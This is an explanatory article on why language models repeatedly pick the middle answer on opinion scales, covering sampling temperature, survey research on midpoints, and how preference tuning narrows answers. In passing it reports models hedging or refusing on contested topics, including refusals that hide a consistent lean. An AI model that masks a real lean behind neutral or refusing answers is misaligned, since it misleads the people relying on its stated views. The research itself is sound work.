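# When a language model always picks the middle answer: neutrality, trained avoidance or mode collapse

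## What is being observed when a model gives the same middle answer every time?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers who study the opinions in that text usually use the same method as pollsters. They give the model a statement and a scale of possible answers, then record which one it picks. They repeat the question because the model's answer can vary. On some questions, every run gives the same answer, and on contested subjects that answer is sometimes the middle one, "neither agree nor disagree".

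A model might always give the middle answer because it has no lean, because its developer trained it to stay out of arguments, or because training removed the variety from everything it produces. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how the answer scale works, how a model picks an answer, and what people mean when they choose the middle.

The row of answers is an opinion scale, often called a Likert scale after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who described it in 1932. A typical scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so one answer gives both the direction and the strength of a view. Only scales with an odd number of options have a midpoint. An even number pushes every respondent to one side, a format survey designers call forced choice. Analysts who score the midpoint as a 3 assume that whoever picks it holds a view about halfway between the extremes.

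### How a model arrives at an answer

A tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), *The Token Not Taken*, sets out the computation. Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a survey question only a few tokens matter, for instance the digits 1 to 5. If z_i is the score of option i, its probability is

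p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. The program then has to pick. Under greedy decoding it takes the most probable token every time; under sampling it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

In one of the tutorial's examples, four options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the leading option to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers that option to 45 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option. In a survey run at temperature zero, any model will give nearly the same answer each time a question is repeated, so we can't infer anything about its views from the repetition. A fixed answer shows that one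 option holds almost all of the probability only when the program is sampling.

Raising the temperature is a limited remedy. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature divides every score by the same number, so it can flatten or sharpen the model's preferences but never reorder them. Flattening them enough can also be impractical. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. On some of these tasks, they measured a gap of more than 14 between the two highest scores. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the second answer less than one-millionth as likely as the first. Recovering a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed a maximum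 of 2.

Raising the temperature spreads a model's probability more evenly across the possible answers. On an ordered scale, this tends to pull the average answer towards the centre, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes. An average of 3 can therefore come from a model that scatters its answers over the whole scale, which is almost the opposite of a model that answers 3 every time.

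The scores come from training, which has two phases. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological tests to these systems, describes both phases for readers outside the field. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and preference tuning, which shifts the model towards whichever of two answers a judge rated higher. The result is a tuned model, the kind that nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using.

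Comparing a base model with its tuned successor is an imperfect way to find out what post-training has done to the answers, because some of the variety it removes is failure to follow the question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers for each of a set of short invented cases. The tuned models varied less than human respondents did. The base models varied more than the tuned ones, but they also gave far more invalid replies, and the paper warns against reading much into their answers.

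### Three kinds of spread

Researchers often report that a model's answers vary too little, which can mean three different things. They may put one question to one model many times and measure the spread across runs. They may measure how widely the answers range across the questions in one completed questionnaire. Or, as is now common in market research, they may write prompts that each describe a person (a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Porto) and measure the spread across many of these simulated respondents. Collapsed variance, the subject here, is a narrow spread across runs of a single question, and it implies nothing definite about the other two spreads.

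All three appear in *Plausible but Not Valid*, in which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work.

- **Across runs.** They repeated a panel of 30 simulated respondents 20 times on 31 of the models. Two repeats typically differed by only 0.05 scale points in the average answer to an item.
- **Across questions.** Within one completed questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.79 points, against 1.19 for the human employees.
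- **Across simulated respondents.** On one of the instruments, a scale of work performance, the median model's spread on a given item was 55 percent of the human spread.

The total spread of a model's answers can be close to the human total even when its answers for any one kind of person vary far too little. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. Re-running the models on one profile produced only 12 percent as much variation as there is among real people with the same profile. Differences between profiles, however, affected the models' answers far more than they affect people's. In units of human answer variance, the profile accounted for 0.62 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.19 in humans. Since the profile explained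 about 70 percent of Gemini's own variance, the total variance of its answers must have been nearly nine tenths of the human total.

A high share of variance between respondents is weak evidence that any single answer is fixed. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that about 96 percent of the variance in a model's forecasts lay between 6,075 survey observations rather than between three repeated calls. This means the repeated calls were stable compared with the large differences in the inputs, but each forecast could still have varied from call to call.

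For a single question, the two main measures are variance and entropy. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of runs that gave option i. It measures, in bits, how unpredictable the answer is, from 0 when every run agrees to 2.32 when five options come up equally often. Some studies use a cruder measure, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The examples below apply all three measures to five invented sets of 50 runs.

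| Fifty answers to one question | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Share of most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every time | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 every time | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 in 45 runs, 4 in 5 runs | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 1 in 25 runs, 5 in 25 runs | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Each option in 10 runs | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.32 | 20% |

Three of the rows have a mean of exactly 3 but differ in variance and entropy. The top two rows have the same variance and entropy, although one model always gives the middle answer and the other always strongly agrees, so a report of "zero variance" must also state which answer the model gave. Variance and entropy rank the last two rows differently because variance depends on how far apart the options are, while entropy ignores their order and spacing. A model that swings between the extremes therefore has the highest variance in the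 table but less than half the maximum entropy.

Published figures sometimes compare the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs with the spread of answers among different people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found a mean entropy of 1.24 bits on a six-item scale when the prompt gave no information about who was answering, against 2.20 bits for a real population. The proper counterpart to fifty runs of one prompt would be one person answering the same question fifty times with no memory of the earlier occasions, and nobody knows how much those answers would vary.

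A model can also give the midpoint fifty times in a row and still lean toward one side. Suppose it gives the midpoint a score of 8, "agree" 4, "strongly agree" 2, "disagree" 1 and "strongly disagree" 0. At a temperature of 1, the midpoint has a probability of about 98 percent, and about a third of fifty-run series will contain only midpoints. Yet the two "agree" options together are almost seventeen times as probable as the two "disagree" options. A researcher with access to the probabilities can see this lean, but the fifty answers alone may show no trace of it.

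### What people mean by the midpoint

Survey researchers have worried about the middle option for decades, because people choose it for reasons other than holding a middling view. For example, "neither agree nor disagree" is a truthful response to "The Prime Minister is doing a good job" both for someone who has never thought about it and for someone who has thought about it and considers the performance average.

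The most direct way to find out what a middle answer means is to ask the person who gave it, as Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) did in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*. In a 2008 face-to-face survey of 3,113 people in Britain, interviewers asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed its dangers. They then asked anyone who picked the "neither" option whether they had no real opinion on the issue, had an opinion "right in the middle", or meant something else.

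Neutral opinions accounted for only 16 percent of the midpoint answers on the European Commission, 13 percent on nanotechnology and 25 percent on modified food. Most of the rest came from people who had no opinion. After coders had sorted the "something else" replies, between 69 and 84 percent of midpoint choices, depending on the question, counted as a "hidden don't know".

*Middle alternatives revisited* tested whether these people picked the middle because the answer card did not list "don't know". Half of a fresh sample got a card with that option, and the share choosing the midpoint on the European Commission question hardly moved, from 24.7 to 23.9 percent. The paper's explanation is that people who feel they ought to have a view choose the midpoint because they are embarrassed to admit they lack one. In keeping with this, 46 percent of the hidden don't-knows on that question said they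 were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who had said "don't know" openly.

These percentages should not be generalized far, because the study deliberately used subjects that few people think about, and its authors expect hidden don't-knows to be rarer on familiar ones. *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) also gives a more favorable view of the midpoint. It gave about 1,600 Americans personality questionnaires in two versions, with and without a midpoint. When the midpoint was gone, more than 90 percent of the people who had chosen it moved to plain "agree" or "disagree" rather than to either extreme. Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as a sign that most people use the midpoint properly. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a person with no opinion would probably also choose a mild answer when pressed. A more relevant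 finding for detecting a lean is that on scales where most respondents tended to agree, the former midpoint choosers tended to agree as well, so some of them had a lean that the middle answer hid.

The same study found that the midpoint worked least well on scales about honesty and about treating others with respect. Its authors suspect that a minority chose it there to avoid an awkward admission. Kulas and Stachowski's *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales* found that people take relatively long over a middle answer, often mean "it depends" by it, and choose it more when the item is unclear. Some respondents may also lean one way but pick the middle to save themselves the effort of working out where they stand, which the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick called "satisficing".

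Among people, a middle answer may reflect a moderate view, indecision, ignorance, a bad question, or a wish to keep quiet. Only some of this applies to language models. A model does not get tired of an interviewer, but its training may have given it something that works like discretion, and it may lack an opinion more completely than any person does. The follow-up question that worked so well in Britain is less useful with a model, because the training that shaped its first answer also shaped its explanation.

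### What the pattern could mean in a model

A genuinely neutral model leans towards neither side of the question, so its middle answer is accurate. No other format, task or measurement would reveal a consistent lean.

In trained avoidance, post-training has trained the model not to take sides on certain subjects, so it refuses, hedges or chooses the midpoint. The model may or may not have an underlying lean. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) interpreted the behaviour of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model this way. In their tests, both models often avoided political statements instead of favouring a side.

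Under mode collapse, post-training has concentrated the model's output on its single most likely answer, whatever the subject, so a model with only a slight preference for the midpoint gives it every time. This can happen on questions unrelated to politics. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls.

An explanation has to account for both why the answer never changes and why it lies in the middle. Mode collapse readily explains the repetition, but not why the model favours 3 over 4. Avoidance gives a reason for choosing the middle. Neutrality does too, though a respondent with no leaning could just as well vary between 2, 3 and 4. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model on the same question. The questionnaire may also contribute, because a model that tends to decline is left with the midpoint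 if the form offers no way to decline. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues insist that a middle category is not the same as an option not to answer.

A fourth possibility is that the model has no stable attitude to report. In 1992 the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that a person's survey answer is an average over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so a different moment or a different preceding question yields a different answer. Applied to a model, this would mean that its answer depends on the particular prompt and reflects no general attitude. Ye and colleagues use terms such as "personality" and "values" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without making any claim about an inner state, and they concede that sensitivity to prompts and context makes even this limited usage harder to defend.

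The evidence is mixed. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models received three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5 percent of the valid pairs. Averages were much more consistent. Across 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' mean scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.915, which suggests that something in the answers is stable. However, the order and labels of the options strongly affect models' survey answers, and earlier work reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that correcting for this effect moves the answers towards an even spread over all the options.

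Repeating a question word for word cannot detect this kind of instability, because a model may consistently give one answer to one wording and a different answer to another. In the Lithuanian study, switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 scale points, about five times the difference between two repeats in the same language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives each model a political questionnaire four times in each of several languages, then compares the effect of changing the language with the variance between the four runs. A neutral model should stay near the middle through such changes, while the answers of a model with no attitude would change with the wording and land on the midpoint for some wordings.

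## How often are a model's answers fixed, and how often is the fixed answer the middle one?

Repeating the same answer and favouring the middle one are separate tendencies, and a model can show either without the other. Most studies measure only one of them, and a result about one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other.

### How much repeated answers vary

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with the survey participants they were role-playing. One test uses a personality questionnaire in which three statements appear twice, word for word. People gave the same answer both times in about 73 percent of cases, and seven of the nine models did so more often. Gemma 4 31B was the most consistent, at 99 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B the least, at 54 percent. Eight of the models ran at a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding cannot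 explain the result. Copying might explain some of it, because a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt in tasks that present questions one after another.

The benchmark also includes questions about values in several equivalent wordings. People answered consistently across the wordings about 85 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout about 90 percent, and the other eight models every time. This counts against the idea that a model has no attitude and merely reacts to the prompt, at least when the change of wording is small. But Scout's other results show that a model can give steady answers without holding a position. Scout repeated its answers to the duplicated personality statements about 93 percent of the time, but it endorsed both or rejected both statements in about 21 percent of opposite pairs, compared with 8 percent for people.

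Results are similar when a single prompt is repeated more times. *Probable but Not Valid* reports a median entropy of 0.32 nats (0.46 bits) for the 20 repeats in the Lithuanian study, about what a model produces when one answer in ten differs from the rest. The figure could also arise if a model never varied its answer on some items and varied it a good deal on others.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about responsibility in health care, ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 percent of the runs. The paper compares these figures with chance levels of 20 percent on a five-point scale and 14 percent on a seven-point scale. Those levels are too low, because in a small sample one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. If a model picked at random among five options ten times,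 its most common answer would make up about 38 percent of the runs on average. The models were well above that, but many of their answers were not fixed. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 84 percent will give it in all ten runs only about one time in six.

### How often models choose the midpoint

*Probable but Not Valid*, the October 2026 follow-up to the Lithuanian study, also provides the most evidence on midpoints. It covers 47 models that generate text and 14 "decision models", a new kind of service that returns a probability for each point of a scale instead of text. Eleven of the text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, came out after the first study. Each model answered the original 68 items on behalf of 100 of the Lithuanian employees. The items come from four questionnaires on work performance, attitudes to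 change, engagement with change and engagement with work. The first three use a five-point scale and the last uses a seven-point scale.

| Respondents | Answers at the midpoint | Answers at either end | Spread relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 employees | 21% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 38% | 3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 2% | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 0% | 0.39 |
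| Range of 14 decision models | 22–43% | 0–20% | 0.24–0.59 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the answers to a typical item across respondents, as a fraction of the human value. Every model chose the midpoint at least as often as the employees did, and most chose it clearly more often. The models almost never chose the ends of the scale. The text-generating models are still better described as moderate than as neutral, because the median one gave roughly six in ten of its answers between the midpoint and the ends, such as a 2 or a 4 on a five-point scale.

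Newer models do not seem to give more varied or more extreme answers than older ones. The median spread of answers was 46 percent of the human value for the 11 recent releases and 56 percent for the 36 older models. The recent releases gave 2 percent of their answers at the ends of the scale, compared with 4 percent for the older models. Neither difference is statistically reliable, because none of the ten comparisons between the two groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

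When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė piloted their first study, several models defaulted to 3 on the five-point scales. The researchers therefore told the models to use the full range and not to adjust their answers to make a good impression (social desirability). They kept the same prompt for the text-generating models in the follow-up. Without it, the share of midpoint answers would probably have been higher.

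In this survey, however, the midpoint often has a meaning of its own. On the work performance questionnaire, respondents rate how often a statement is true, from "never" to "always", and the middle option is "sometimes". For one employee and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", the decision model Jev 1.13 gave "sometimes" a probability of 53 percent, "often" 30 percent and "rarely" 15 percent. The most probable answer is "sometimes", which is scored 3, and the average of 3.15 also rounds to 3, so both of the usual ways of turning the probabilities into one answer give the midpoint. The recorded 3 doesn't show that "often" was twice as likely as "rarely".

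The audit's topics were not politically contested, and the models were playing employees. It is therefore strong evidence that models avoid the ends of a scale when they simulate people, but much weaker evidence of how they answer when someone asks for their own view of abortion or immigration.

### Asking for a sentence instead of a number

Some of the bunching around the middle answer comes from asking the model for a number. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play the participants in 57 surveys, in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. When asked directly for a rating from 1 to 5, the models usually gave a 3, occasionally a 2 or a 4, and almost never a 1 or a 5. Most of the real participants had answered 4 or 5.

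The researchers then had the models write a short statement about whether they would buy the product. They converted each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its similarity to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. They gave each point a probability in proportion to that similarity. They compared the results with human answers using a score that equals 1 when two distributions are identical and falls as the gap between their cumulative shares grows. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with free text, and Gemini's rose from 0.39 to 0.80.

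Part of this gain comes from the method itself, because measuring similarity to five statements always spreads some probability over several points. In a second procedure that avoids this problem, a fresh copy of the same model read each free-text answer and gave it a single whole number, and the scores still reached 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Gemini. Free text therefore helps, but Maier and colleagues found that the fresh copy also needed examples of which answers deserve which rating to avoid the same narrow distribution.

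Although the direct ratings varied little, their averages for the 57 products correlated with the human averages at about 80 percent of the maximum that the noise in the human data allows. Maier and colleagues attribute this entirely to the occasional 2s and 4s. When they changed the prompt to push the models towards higher ratings, the distribution became slightly more realistic, but the ranking of the products became worse.

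How closely a model's ratings match its free-text answers depends on the model. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave models situations in which a government restricts a right, for example after a natural disaster. They compared the models' ratings, from "strongly reject" to "strongly endorse", with paragraph-length answers that GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale. The two formats gave quite different results for Llama 3.3 70B but similar ones for Qwen 2.5 72B.

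### Fixed answers away from the middle

A model can also give the same answer every time at a point well away from the centre. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas from evolutionary biology, then made unsupported claims about the genetic interests of ethnic groups and claimed, also without support, that migration harms them. For comparison, the models also rated one well-established statement, which they scored between 95 and 100 on average, and one refuted statement, which they scored between 0 and 5.

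In tests in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a number in all 15 runs on the chatbot's website and explained that a rating would lend the claims scientific credibility. Through the API, the interface for software developers, it answered 25 in all 20 runs.

The midpoint of this scale is 50, so an answer of 25 is doubtful rather than neutral, and closer to the refuted claim than to the established one. The lack of variation means little, because the researchers had set the API temperature to zero. Under that setting, 9 of the 19 model versions in the November test each gave the same number every time. Those numbers were 15, 25, 30, 40, 45 and 70, so no model always answered 50.

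Whether a model's answer is fixed can depend on the interface. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test on eight model versions, using both the API and the web interface that ordinary users see. For four of them, the answers had a standard deviation of zero through the API but between 4.0 and 14.4 on the web. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered 15 every time through the API and anywhere from 15 to 60 on the web.

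The Claude case shows that a model can give the same number every time in one setting and consistently refuse in another. A survey that used only the API would have missed the refusals. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also answered 25 every time through the API, and 25 may be the rating these models give such a statement rather than a substitute for refusing. The cause of the difference between the API and the website is unknown, because companies can add hidden instructions and safety filters to their websites that outside researchers cannot inspect. Later, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 15 through the API and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 on the web, both without refusing.

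The clearest counter-evidence on contested social questions comes from *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025). *Think Again!* tested ten models on 20 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and sport, and repeated every question five times at the models' default sampling settings. Each question had a neutral option and a separate option to refuse. On topics with two opposing sides, strong answers scored 1 or −1, mild answers 0.5 or −0.5, and neutral answers 0.

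They used these scores to calculate reliability and a non-neutrality index. Reliability is 1 when all five answers to a question are the same, and it falls as the answers move apart. The non-neutrality index is the average size of the scores regardless of direction, with refusals counted as 0. Reliability was high for every model, between 0.89 and 0.99. Non-neutrality varied much more, from 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B.

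Llama 3.3 70B had the highest value on both measures, so its answers hardly ever changed and were the least neutral. A mild answer counts for only 0.5, so an average of 0.79 requires at least 58 percent of answers to be at the very ends of the scale. These results call for caution because Llama 3.3 70B also drafted the survey's questions, and no independent experts checked them for balance.

Neutrality also varied by subject. All ten models favoured LGBTQ+ inclusion, with average scores between 0.65 and 0.91 in that direction, while their answers on individualism and religion were more often neutral. On free speech, models took strong positions on individual questions, but these pointed in opposite directions and averaged out to near zero.

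Refusals could also hide a lean toward one side. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo refused to answer about 91 percent of the time, and its few answers all took the strongest pro-choice position. When Kour and colleagues asked the models directly which side of each topic they agreed with more, the responses were more neutral than the models' answers to the detailed questions.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Within each family, the newer version was less neutral than the older one. But in the Lithuanian audit, the newest models had, if anything, a narrower range of answers. The two results are compatible because the first concerns models' own stated opinions and the second their imitation of employees. Together they are evidence against any simple trend towards the middle.

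GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, also gave a narrow range of answers in the Artificial Societies Benchmark. Human participants used all eleven positions on a question about immigration, but the model used only positions 6 to 10 when it answered for them. The question comes from the European Social Survey, which numbers such scales from 0 to 10, so all the model's answers were above the midpoint, 5. This range is across simulated people rather than across runs.

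### How common the combination is

Low variation across runs is more widespread than heavy use of the midpoint. It appears in nearly every study here, including those of 2026 models, although the amount of variation depends on the model, the question and the temperature. Models that simulate survey respondents also commonly choose the midpoint, but many of their answers fall elsewhere. If the midpoint answers in the Lithuanian audit are about as stable as the others, roughly a third of a typical model's answers there are both nearly fixed and in the middle. This is a rough estimate for one survey, on subjects that few people argue about.

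A single rate would not mean much for models' own views on contested subjects. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models choose neutral options when stating their preferences, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent. Studies of the newest models mostly have them play assigned people, so they cannot settle how often those models give a fixed middle answer when speaking for themselves. A model whose answers have stopped varying does not necessarily settle on the middle. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were almost completely stable, and most of them were at the ends of the scale.

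## Why does post-training narrow a model's answers?

Base models usually vary their answers more than the tuned models made from them, so post-training is the most likely cause when a model's answer never changes. There is a mathematical account of why post-training reduces variety, and several studies have measured how much is lost at each step. The account predicts fixed answers, but whether they fall in the middle of the scale depends on which answers the model favored before post-training.

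### How mode collapse got its name

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that sometimes produced only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, made the term popular among people who study language models. Its author, who writes as janus, had been experimenting with OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

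In the post's first example, the model would not commit to an answer. When asked "Are bugs real?", it replied that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words each time, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent. An earlier base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

At first, janus suspected that the model had overlearned a pattern from its fine-tuning examples, probably a way of answering controversial questions without alienating anybody. A question about bugs might look enough like a controversial one to trigger the stock reply. That would be trained avoidance, but the model's answers also narrowed where there was nothing to avoid. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, and its continuations of a story kept reaching the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about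 bugs, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but added a correction after learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto the answer 97.

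That result does not rule out RLHF as a cause either. One commenter who had used both models found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike, and argued that next-token entropy can miss this kind of sameness, because a model's wording can vary even when all its stories end the same way. The follow-up's author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure. The model that made mode collapse famous is therefore evidence that fine-tuning on examples can cause it, but showing that RLHF also causes it requires other evidence.

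### The arithmetic of preference tuning

Preference tuning rewards a model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving away from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this stage and π(y) the probability afterwards. The reward r(y) is a score that predicts how much raters will like the answer. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

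The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

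π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). When β is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. DPO does without a separate reward score but aims at the same solution.

What happens when the raters disagree? Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two answers, A and B. The usual statistical model of ratings, the Bradley–Terry model, links the difference in reward to the share p of raters who prefer A: r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)]. Substituting this into the solution gives

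π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer A, that β is 0.1, and that the model started with even odds. The raters favour A by 1.5 to 1. Raised to the power of 1/β, which is 10, these odds become about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, and at the lower end even a tiny majority makes the model give the preferred answer nearly every time. The table shows how often the tuned model would answer A, starting from even odds.

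| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model's answers match the division among the raters only when β is 1. The formula treats the midpoint like any other answer. A could be "neither agree nor disagree" or "strongly agree", and the outcome depends on which one raters reward.

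Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term, because its weight, β, controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. They propose giving variety its own weight. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward narrows the answers and that the KL term only resists this. The 2026 paper is right about the cause, because without the KL term the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. But Slocum and colleagues have identified why developers cannot easily fix the problem by raising β. A higher β restores variety only by making the model follow the raters' preferences less closely.

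Some exaggeration of the majority view may be useful. In the preference data used in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and researchers think that much of this was random error. A model that follows the majority filters out such errors, which improves its answers to factual questions. But when raters disagree about abortion, the minority have not made a mistake, and a model that follows the majority loses a real difference of opinion.

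The formula describes the ideal end point, which training may not reach. Training may stop early and leave more variety than the formula predicts, or overshoot and leave less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training that marks answers only as valid or invalid. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of valid answers. If it can't and β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the original model, so training tends towards a model that repeats a few safe answers. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

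### Why familiar answers win

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even when raters have no view about which answer is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people like things they have seen before and more readily believe statements that are easy to read.

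To look for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, they used the probability that a base model gave to the text. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. In the researchers' model of the reward,

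r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equal correctness does not guarantee equal quality, however. More predictable text may also be clearer, and in that case part of α reflects a sensible preference.

Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

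If the possible answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. Training then raises each original probability to the power γ and rescales the results, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by γ. With β at 0.1, the two estimates of α would make γ about 7. This figure is rough because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

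Even a smaller γ of 5 can turn a mild tendency toward the middle of an opinion scale into an almost fixed middle answer. Suppose that before preference tuning a model gives the answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The fifth powers of these numbers are 0.00001, 0.00032, 0.01024, 0.00032 and 0.00001, which add up to 0.0109. After tuning, the midpoint's probability is 0.01024 / 0.0109, or about 94 percent.

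If the model starts out polarised, the same process nearly eliminates the midpoint. With starting probabilities of 0.36, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.34, the midpoint falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, while "strongly disagree" rises to 57 percent and "strongly agree" to 43 percent. The table also shows a nearly flat starting distribution and a γ of 50, which would require a much smaller β.

| Starting probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Midpoint at the start | Midpoint at γ = 5 | Midpoint at γ = 50 |
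|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 40% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 | 22% | 31% | 98% |
| 0.36, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.34 | 10% | 0.1% | effectively 0% |

In the nearly flat case, the midpoint begins only two percentage points ahead of its neighbours, but strong narrowing turns it into a fixed answer, so that answer is weak evidence of conviction. In the polarised case, the model begins almost evenly divided between the two sides, but a γ of 50 puts about 95 percent on "strongly disagree", so its fixed answer is at the end of the scale.

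Narrowing alone therefore does not explain why a model always picks the midpoint on a question where its answers were polarised before post-training. Something else has to move probability to the middle. Raters may reward neutral answers, the fine-tuning examples may contain many of them, or the model may tend to pick certain numbers.

### Fixed answers with no opinion behind them

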